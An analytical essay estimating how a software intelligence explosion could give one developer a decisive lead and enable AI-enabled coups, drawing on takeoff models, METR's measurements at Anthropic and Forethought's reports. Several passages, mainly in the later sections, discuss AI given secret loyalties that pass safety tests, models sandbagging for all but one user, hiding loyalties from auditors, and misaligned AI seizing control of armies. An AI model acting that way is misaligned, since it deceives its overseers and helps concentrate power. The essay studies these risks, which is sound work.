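The main objection to the model is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, a vast AI workforce might spend most of its time waiting for results.

The law of motion only partly accounts for this, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power, though less and less efficiently. With 900 times the labour and the same chips, research effort rises 30-fold. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is 1 in this model. If it were 0.5 (an invented value), and labour and experiments were equally important at the start, research effort could never more than double, however many AI researchers the company ran.

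Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is only about one year of recent progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the loop could start without producing a fast takeoff, so the probability of a fast takeoff given a software intelligence explosion would be well below the near-certainty suggested earlier. Every case would fall in the slowest group above, and the invented total would drop from 7.8% to 1%.

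Defenders of the model reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have repeatedly done this for both experiments and training runs. Davidson and Houlden add that the most important experiments may be those close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew as chips became more plentiful, so researchers could never do many more of them, yet software still improved. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, researchers guessed that they would work about 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. These replies make a hard cap less likely, but they rest on past trends and guesses, and no one has tested how a leading AI company would perform with 900 times the labour and no new chips.

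The objection also implies that the initial speed-up and r are correlated, though the simulation draws them from separate ranges. If experiments matter more than Davidson and Houlden think, so that α is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the initial speed-up from their equation falls from 15 to about 4, and r falls from 1.2 to 0.6 (with β unchanged). If experiments matter less, both rise. Drawing the two separately produces too many runs in which a high value of one offsets a low value of the other. Linking them would put more runs in both tails and probably raise the 18%.

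### How short a research cycle can get

If r stayed at 2.4, the doubling times in the table would keep shrinking and their total would be only about 100 days, by which time software would have doubled infinitely many times. On a graph, this is a vertical asymptote, a date by which the curve passes every finite height. Davidson and Houlden avoid the asymptote by adding a limit on how far software can improve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that an asymptote is hard to get even without such a limit.

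Equations like the law of motion treat improvement as continuous, but AI would build its successors in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it has a minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote however large the steps are. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of how an asymptote could arise. If AI researchers double the speed of their own computers in two years, the faster researchers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The steps needn't get larger, but the generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

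Doubling time can mislead here. If each new system took three months to build but improved on its predecessor by ever larger factors, the doubling time would approach zero while the generation time stayed at three months. Growth would be faster than exponential, without an asymptote. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent on A in the growth equation. Davidson and Houlden's median values correspond to 1.05 on that scale, and both versions of r cross 1 at the same point.)

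Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but designing a better way of training models takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines takes decades. The faster kinds of improvement would probably soon run out if the slower parts stayed the same. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up from exponential growth at human speed to much faster exponential growth at machine speed, continue at that rate for a while and then level off.

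A minimum generation time affects the upper tail much more than the middle. Suppose each generation takes at least three months (an invented figure), so that at most four fit into a year. Three years of progress in one year would then require each generation to multiply effective computing power by about 5.6, and ten years of progress would require a factor of about 316. With one-month generations, the factors would be 1.8 and 6.8. So someone who expects long training runs to remain necessary can still expect a fast takeoff while putting the probability of ten years of progress in one year much lower than 18%. But Ord doesn't think that ruling out an asymptote makes the process safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

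### How much AI research AI does now

Partial automation already seems to be speeding up progress. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included.

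According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't properly check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

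Two years of progress in one year is less than the three that Davidson and Houlden use, but it came before full automation. If software normally supplies half of progress and computing power kept growing at its usual rate, software would have had to improve about three times as fast as usual to double the total. That is already within the range of 2 to 32 times they gave for full automation. This is a reason to give more weight to the gradual version of their model, which has the larger upper tail.

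In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software improves two to three times as fast as before, and works out how much faster researchers must be working to produce that. If labour and experiments are about equally important, labour must have sped up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because recent progress has used up easy improvements, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. She assumes the same substitution between labour and computing power as Davidson and Houlden do, so her result doesn't resolve the dispute over experiments. But if METR is right about the cause, the hard cap in the example above looks too strict, because under that cap even unlimited labour could not have doubled the pace of software progress.

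None of this measures r. METR estimated how fast capabilities improve, but r also depends on how much research effort each improvement took, which is hard to measure when AI supplies much of the effort. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is weak evidence against a sharp fall in returns. Even a precise value of r would describe only the period measured, and Ord warns that a short stretch of data can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change later.

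Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's own index of how much of its AI research is done by AI. The company compiled about 15,000 research tasks from internal records, and Claude models studied how staff did them and rated how far AI had automated each one. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Because Claude models rated Claude's own work, the trend is probably more informative than the exact level.

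The amount of code AI writes is a less reliable guide to the pace of research. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, even instant code would only double their output. One commenter discussing an analysis by Kwa, who works at METR, described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. So the share of code AI writes can approach 100% long before AI does all the research.

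### Forecasts from November 2026

On 27 November 2026 Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. According to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

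In the debate, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, a loop would run for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives a 12–18% chance of progress that fast, but only once full automation has arrived, whereas Erdil's range includes the chance that it doesn't arrive within the three years. The comparison is rough because his description was loose, but Erdil, a leading sceptic, appears to give such fast progress at least as high a probability as the model does.

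Other forecasters give higher estimates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Like the simulation's results, this probability is conditional, so anyone who expects companies or governments to slow AI development should lower it. These forecasters also follow much of the same evidence and argue with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

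Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at up to 20%. He therefore seems to think that automation will most likely take a decade or more, with a smaller chance that the loop takes off within three years. Averaging these possibilities into one moderate speed would leave out the fast cases, which are the most likely to produce a decisive lead.

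## When faster progress becomes a decisive lead

A follower that is three months behind has roughly the AI that the leader had three months ago. The gap in capability between them is the progress the leader has made since then, so faster progress widens it. This is the main reason to expect a software intelligence explosion and a decisive lead to occur together.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If progress runs at s times that pace and a follower is m months behind, the leader has 10^(s × m/12) times as much effective compute as the follower.

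| Follower's lag | At the recent pace | Three years of progress in one | Ten years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 5.6 | 316 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 32 | 100,000 |

Progress compounds, so if a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, tripling the pace cubes the ratio between them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) equates twelve tenfold increases with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so each jump is roughly a thousandfold increase. At the recent pace, a three-month lag is a twelfth of a jump. It would be a quarter of a jump if three years of progress fit into one year, and five-sixths if ten years did.

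### How large a gap would be decisive

Effective compute measures inputs to AI, but whether a lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do to everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that the Gulf War shows how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI could go from roughly human-level to much more capable in that time.

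The Gulf War analogy works best for a single battle. The United States had a similar technological advantage in Afghanistan in 2001 and still failed to achieve its political aims there. The Gulf War coalition also already had its weapons, whereas a developer whose software leaps ahead would have designs but no factories. Aschenbrenner answers that superhuman hacking might disable rival militaries without much new hardware. If he is wrong, a lead of a few months could run out before the developer has built anything.

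### Whether followers speed up too

In the table, a follower's lag in months stays the same while progress accelerates. Kokotajlo relied on a similar assumption in 2019 when he argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a soft takeoff, in which many projects speed up gradually.

Kokotajlo argued that during the industrial era, a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage. A project could build such a lead without out-innovating the rest of the world, because it could use everyone's published ideas while hiding its own. Spying and leaks would still happen at roughly human speed. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to make a bomb. Kokotajlo put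 the chance that some project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

Christiano objected that a project that sells nothing and keeps its ideas private should fall behind projects that trade, because it gives up revenue that would buy more chips and can't get other firms' private ideas in exchange for its own. Kokotajlo replied that investors, or a government using taxes, could fund a secretive project for a few years. Christiano accepted that a major state might pull ahead this way.

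Kokotajlo later concluded that the original argument contained a big mistake. He still thought a soft takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, but he now saw a "strong automatic force" against this to the extent that the takeoff was spread among many projects.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and a common cause, such as AI tools that anyone can buy, makes all developers ten times as fast on the same day. The follower still has to make up three months of progress at the old pace, which now takes nine days, so the gap in effective compute stays at a factor of 1.8. If each developer instead speeds up only when it builds its own automated researchers, the leader works at the new pace for three months before the follower speeds up, and the gap grows to a factor of 316.

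Whether faster progress gives a developer a larger lead depends on how much access its rivals have to the source of the speedup. In most intelligence explosions, rivals would probably have partial access. A developer that sells its best models lets its rivals' engineers use them too, but it may keep its newest model and its training methods to itself.

### Software, chips and factories

Forethought's comparison of three kinds of intelligence explosion gives another reason the source of the speed matters. Besides the software explosion, it covers an AI-technology explosion, in which AI must also design better chips, and a full-stack explosion, in which AI and robots must also build more of them.

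| Explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow, in factors of ten | Who has control or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | about 50% | about 12 | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
| AI-technology | Adapting factories and printing chips (many months) | about 75% | about 18 | Also the chip supply chain, including firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
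| Full-stack | Building chip factories (years) | about 90% | about 23, using energy on Earth | Also mining, construction and energy firms, perhaps with China and the Gulf states heavily involved |

The probabilities are rough estimates. They apply only if AI has already automated the relevant work, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

Power is narrowest in a software explosion because the leader already has everything it needs. Nobody has to ship it a new machine, so no supplier can bargain, delay or refuse. Chip design brings in companies in several countries, each with some influence over whether progress continues. Building chips brings in much of the industrial economy, and the years it takes to build a factory also give rivals and governments time to respond. (Even a software explosion needs electricity and a government willing to let it run, so the leader is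 never completely self-sufficient.)

The kinds of intelligence explosion most likely to accelerate are therefore the ones that spread power most widely. A fast takeoff driven by a surge in chip production is weaker evidence of a decisive lead than one driven by software. Someone who raises their probability of a fast takeoff because of progress on robot-built factories shouldn't assume that a decisive lead is as likely as it would be after a software explosion.

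Forethought expects a software explosion to happen first in the United States, where most of the chips and leading developers are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If chips run both the automated researchers and their experiments, Davidson and Houlden's growth equation implies that a developer with half as many chips progresses about a third more slowly from the same starting point. Suppose the leader takes a year to make ten years of progress, and a rival with half the chips starts three months later. The rival needs about 18 months to make the same progress, so its three-month delay grows to nine months. A rival with a seventh of the chips, roughly China's position relative to the United States, would progress only about 30% as fast as the leader.

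### Copying and catching up

A follower can also copy the leader, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of relying on it, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how Chinese developers then went two months without a notable release, which many people took as confirmation of the charge. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best American models. Moonshot had attributed the strength of the previous version, K3, to original design work. 佘 considers the new release a counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress is all distillation. The release is fairly good evidence that followers can keep up without easy copying, but it doesn't establish how much copying helped, since Moonshot could have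 used outputs collected before the defences improved.

Theft could close a gap faster. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the key algorithms or a trained model's weights from poorly secured American companies. Thieves who got only the algorithms would still have to train a model, which now takes about three months. Those who got the weights could run the automated researchers at once and start their own intelligence explosion, though with fewer chips they would progress more slowly. Aschenbrenner adds that they might overtake the leader if they were less cautious.

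A follower can also catch up when the leader reaches a limit on further progress. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion slows after about three factors of ten. Suppose that two developers with equal chips each cover that distance at ten times the recent pace, and that one starts three months before the other. The leader reaches the limit after 3.6 months, when the follower has covered only half a factor of ten, leaving a 316-fold gap. If the leader then stops improving, the follower catches up three months later. To make its lead last, the leader would have to use its advantage within those three months, perhaps by sabotaging its rival or seizing its chips.

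A higher limit on software progress gives the leader more time before the follower can catch up. If software can improve by the full twelve orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate, the follower will need more than a year to catch up at the same pace. The leader may also be the first to get better chips and automated factories, which can start a new round of progress before the old one ends.

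### How large the leads are now

The leaders' advantage over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how long the leaders' abilities stay out of general reach. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. At the recent pace of progress, these lags correspond to factors of about 1.8 and 3 in effective compute.

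The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the two on cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A longer lag in cybersecurity matters because hacking is one way a software lead might become decisive without new weapons. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may find it easier to tune models for tests they can see, so the public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

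Changes in lags over time are also relevant to Kokotajlo's correction. If everyone shared equally in faster progress, followers' lags, measured in months, should shrink. Epoch AI earlier put the average open-weight lag at three months, and its average since January 2026 is four. Raschka finds no clear shrinkage either: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. This is weak evidence that lags stay roughly fixed as progress speeds up, as the table of gaps assumes. But each average depends on a few releases, and progress has so far sped up only about twofold, far less than it would in an explosion.

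The leader's closest rivals are other proprietary developers, which trail by much less than open-weight models do. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives scores of 169 to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI and 166 to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Eight points on this index correspond to about four months of open-weight lag, so three points correspond to roughly six weeks. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the old record, but later that month *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named it and a new OpenAI model as the top two.

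It can be almost certain that a developer is ahead even when its lead is small. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, although the two are only three points apart. The ranking also varies by field. Lee finds that Astra is ahead in mathematics but Fable 5.1 is ahead in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues find that Astra's successor leads their benchmark overall but also does badly at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). The lead that matters for an intelligence explosion is in AI research, and a general index may not track it well.

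All these comparisons use released models, but as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If one company holds its best model back for six months while its rivals release theirs immediately, the public scores will understate its lead by six months.

The figures also have different implications for companies and countries. No company seems to have more than a few months' lead over its closest competitor, so one company would gain a decisive lead only if the explosion widened a small gap considerably. The American industry as a whole has a longer lead over China's, and many more chips. A government that brought its companies under one authority, as in the Apex AI scenario, would start with that longer lead.

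### A decisive lead, given an explosion

The chain rule uses P(L given S, T), the probability of a decisive lead given a software intelligence explosion that produces a fast takeoff. Today's small gaps lower the marginal probability of a decisive lead, but they are weaker evidence about this conditional probability, because an explosion could turn a lag of weeks into a large gap.

One way to estimate the probability of a decisive lead is to ask how fast the intelligence explosion would be and whether followers would be shut out of it. If fast takeoffs resemble those in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, about 32% of them would fit at least ten years of progress into one. Suppose there is a 40% chance, a figure invented for illustration, that followers are shut out, meaning they neither share the speed-up nor copy it quickly.

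| Chance of a decisive lead (invented) | Followers shut out | Followers share or copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more years of progress in one | 60% | 15% |
| Three to ten years in one | 10% | 2% |

If the speed of the explosion and whether followers are shut out are unrelated, these figures give P(L given S, T) of about 14%. But they may well be related, since a very fast explosion leaves less time for leaks, theft and imitation. Suppose followers are shut out of 70% of the fastest explosions and 26% of the others, which still averages 40%. P(L given S, T) then rises to about 18%, although neither overall probability has changed.

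Suppose the explosion with fast takeoff has a 25% chance, and a decisive lead has a 1% chance in all other futures (these numbers are also invented). If the chance of a lead given the explosion is 14%, the two occur together with probability 3.5%. The overall probability of a lead is 4.3%, and multiplying that by 25%, as if the two were independent, gives 1.1%, less than a third of the correct figure.

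The estimate should rise if there is proof that a company's private models are many months ahead of anything its rivals have, if weights and algorithms become better protected, or if chips become more concentrated. It should fall if rival companies automate their research within weeks of one another, if stolen or downloadable models prove good enough to start a second explosion, or if software improvements run out early. Long training runs could move it either way, because they slow the leader's explosion but also delay any follower that has stolen the algorithms and still has to train its own model.

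## How a lead affects secrecy and automated enforcement

Once someone has a decisive lead, two terms of the chain rule remain: the chance that only a few people can use the leader's best systems, and the chance that those people can enforce their decisions with machines. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is probably the fullest argument that such advantages tend to occur together. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

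### Forethought's three risk factors

Forethought describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone could give AI a secret loyalty, so that it passes safety tests and appears to serve its owner while working for somebody else. And a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that help them seize power.

Exclusive access is already one of the five factors. Open loyalty resembles automated enforcement, but enforcement can be automated without being loyal to any leader, as with a robot police force that obeyed the courts. Secret loyalty has no counterpart among the five. It affects who really commands the machines, so the estimated probability that automated enforcement leads to extreme concentration should account for it.

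According to Forethought, these dangers make one another more likely. A chief executive whose AI engineers obey every instruction could have them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models without any human employee finding out. Exclusive access helps with both open and secret loyalty. A head of state with a superhuman AI adviser could get good advice on getting a reluctant defence ministry to adopt obedient systems, and a company with much better AI than its auditors could hide things that they lack the tools to detect. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, because a model might fully help the person it is secretly loyal to while underperforming for everyone else.

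Forethought concludes that these interactions make the risk of a coup higher than it would be if the three dangers were independent. The mechanisms are plausible, but they support only a claim about the direction of the effect, not its size. Forethought measures no correlation and gives no conditional probabilities, and its example of all three dangers combined, in which the head of a US government project surrounds the White House with combat robots, is fictional. Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so there are no historical cases from which to estimate a correlation.

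### When correlation raises the total risk

Forethought concludes that the dangers tend to occur together and that they are worse in combination. The total risk depends on both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that exclusive access and loyal automated forces each have a 20% chance of occurring. If they are independent, the chance of both is 4%. If exclusive access raises the chance of loyal forces to 50%, the chance of both is 10%. Suppose also that the chance of a coup is 0.5% with neither factor and 5% with exactly one.

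| Chance of a coup given both factors (invented) | Total risk if independent | Total risk if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (much worse together) | 3.12% | 4.35% |
| 9.5% (the effects add up) | 2.30% | 2.30% |
| 5% (no worse than one alone) | 2.12% | 1.85% |

With the marginal probabilities fixed, correlation between two factors raises the total risk only if having both adds more risk than the sum of what each adds alone. If either factor would be enough by itself, correlation lowers the risk, because fewer futures then contain at least one of them.

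Davidson's view of the combination is more mixed than the report's conclusion suggests. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he says that loyal military AI could be enough alone, since a president who commands a robot army doesn't need a brilliant strategist. He is much less sure about exclusive access alone, and expects that people who had it would mainly use it to get loyal AI into important institutions. If so, exclusive access matters largely because it makes loyal AI more likely. An estimate that already accounts for this shouldn't also include a large increase for the combination.

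### Why a lead encourages secrecy

When rivals' models are about as good as its own, a developer has a commercial reason to release its best model, because customers can go elsewhere. A developer that is far ahead can keep its customers with an older model and hold back its best one while losing little business.

It may also have a good safety reason to do so. Forethought expects developers to withhold superhuman abilities in weapons research and hacking from the public for a long time, and to share less dangerous abilities only after a delay. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It limited access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, who used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with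 its bioweapon filters off* describes a stronger case, an internal system called Model 2 that Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report and had no plans to release.

Neither case meets the earlier definition of exclusive access. The Glasswing partners included Google, a direct competitor, and the public learned of Model 2 from the company that built it. But the cases show that a developer will hold back strong models even when it has no decisive lead. This somewhat weakens the link between a lead and secrecy, because the more secrecy there is without a lead, the less a lead adds.

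A fast takeoff makes any delay before release more important, because much more progress happens in the same few months. A company could therefore keep its current release policy, without trying to hide anything, and still end up with abilities that nobody outside it can match.

Access can also narrow inside the company. Many researchers now need the strongest models to do their jobs. Once AI does the research, executives could keep those models to themselves without slowing progress, and fewer employees would be around to object or talk to journalists. Forethought thinks a chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best systems by citing productivity, and a head of state could do so by citing national security. This part of the argument matters most for power concentration but has the least evidence. No AI company is publicly known to have shut out nearly all of its own researchers.

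### How secrecy lengthens a lead

Rivals can't copy methods they haven't seen or train on the outputs of a model they can't use. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is unusually direct evidence of a company using secrecy to protect its position, though it doesn't show how much the redactions delayed rivals.

Forethought adds that a leader could use a temporary advantage to buy more chips, sabotage competitors, or lobby for restrictions on them. Secrecy might give the leader more time to do these things before anyone reacted. But secrecy has the drawbacks that Christiano pointed out to Kokotajlo, so a company that hid its best model for years might fall behind.

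A lead encourages secrecy and secrecy prolongs a lead, so P(X given L) should be higher than the first effect alone would suggest. A lead must last to be decisive, and some leads will last because the leader kept its systems secret, so a lasting lead is evidence that the leader was already secretive. An estimator can separate the two effects by putting dates on the factors, for example by asking how likely exclusive access is in 2029 if one developer is a given distance ahead at the end of 2028.

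### Outside assessors

Companies have also begun letting outsiders see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead given a METR team access similar to an employee's, aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

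METR has used this freedom to disagree in public. Its staff read a private version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less basis for questioning the company's judgement.

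Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry, shares a building with some employees of AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's later disagreement counts against the suggestion that the arrangement is only for show. The point about authority still stands. A company with a decisive lead would have less to lose by dismissing its assessors, so they are probably less likely to still be at work given such a lead than they are today.

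OpenAI's scheme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

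In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such schemes, which it expects to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo's staff can publish something they learn in a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They can, however, tell the public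 when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

These arrangements reduce secrecy more than they reduce exclusive access. An assessor might reveal that a company has a superhuman hacking system, which could prompt others to act, but courts, legislatures and rivals would still lack a comparable one. The assessors also mostly look for problems other than developers misusing their own models. Apollo, for example, will study whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions. A model that faithfully served an ambitious chief executive might pass, because it would be doing what its developer intended.

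### Automated forces take time to build

A software intelligence explosion could be over before anyone has built an army of machines. Software can spread within hours to every computer that runs it, but building such an army takes factories, testing, money and usually some legislation.

US military plans give a rough idea of the pace. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the armed forces' use of drones and robots. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that two months later the project's leaders set targets of nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and beginning operations by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but the leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one.

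Even an urgent project backed by the defence secretary is expected to need a year to set up a headquarters. A fast takeoff could begin and end after such a command was announced but before it started work. The command is also a long way from automated enforcement. Its official mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, and its planners want the services to create career fields for robotics, which suggests that the machines will still be run by people who could refuse an illegal order.

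The lag makes P(E given S, T, L, X) depend heavily on when the takeoff comes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that loyal automated forces already exist if the takeoff comes in 2028, and a 40% chance if it comes in 2035. Suppose also that a leader without such forces has a 10% chance of building them before the lead runs out. The conditional probability is then 14.5% for the early takeoff and 46% for the late one. An estimator who asked forecasters about robot armies by 2035 and used their 40% as the conditional probability for a 2028 takeoff would overstate it almost threefold.

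The leader wouldn't need to automate a whole army, which shortens the lag. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that it could be enough if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Surveillance would take even less time to automate. A government that already has the cameras, records and legal powers mostly lacks people to go through the material, and AI could do that work without new robots. It would therefore make sense to estimate automated surveillance and automated force separately.

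The takeoff would also speed up military technology. Forethought argues that AI from one leading project could do more thinking about military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that fear of falling behind would push armies to deploy the results quickly. In its most extreme scenario, a company secretly builds a drone force in factories that need no human workers. Davidson grants that this relies much more on what superhuman AI could achieve with little physical infrastructure. In another of Forethought's routes, the leader hacks the state's own military machines. This doesn't require the leader to build anything, but it can work only after the state has deployed those machines widely.

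A fast takeoff therefore probably makes automated forces less likely to be available during the first months of a lead, but more likely to be available a few years later. Whether those later forces help the original leader depends on whether the lead has survived.

### Doubts about loyalty

People planning to seize power with AI have to trust it with weapons. Davidson says a president who knew the available AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals of its own, would be unwise to give it command of a robot army. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, adds that a company executive who built a secretly loyal model would have learned that models can hide their goals, and would have to wonder whether this one was hiding something from its maker too. Filan thinks even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a rogue AI should deter someone who already has a comfortable life.

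Davidson replies that a company might have good tests of its own, and that it would probably have accepted a similar risk when it released the model commercially. He adds that training the model to be loyal to the chief executive needn't make it much more dangerous. But he concedes that to stage a coup, the company would probably have to push its AI into the armed forces faster than it otherwise would, so worries about misalignment that slowed deployment would also slow the coup.

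Doubts about an AI's trustworthiness deter people from handing it power, whether or not the doubts are justified. A president who wrongly trusts the AI would still hand it the army, and may later lose the army to it. A fast takeoff could increase doubt by leaving less time for tests. Outside assessors could reduce it, but if their tests persuaded everyone that a model reliably did what its developer wanted, a usurper would also have one less reason to hesitate. No direct evidence supports either effect, and military competition might overwhelm both.

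### Whether one actor holds both

A joint estimate can go wrong by combining one actor's exclusive access with another actor's control of automated enforcement. In Davidson's account, an AI company gets exclusive access by default because it builds the systems, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in their development. Control of military machines is easier for a president, who can argue openly that they should obey the commander-in-chief. A company would have to hide its control from the military's own security experts, and an auditor with a new test might still discover it five years later. Davidson also imagines hundreds of specialised AI systems running different equipment, and thinks it may be very hard to make all of them secretly obey the same actor.

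Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some company has a 30% chance of exclusive access and that some government has a 30% chance of loyal automated forces. Even if the two always occurred together, the chance that one actor had both could be close to zero. That chance would rise sharply if a government took over the leading AI project, or if a company and a government worked closely enough to count as one small group. Estimators should therefore name the actor in every question about these factors, as in "given that this company has exclusive access, how likely is it that this company controls automated forces?"

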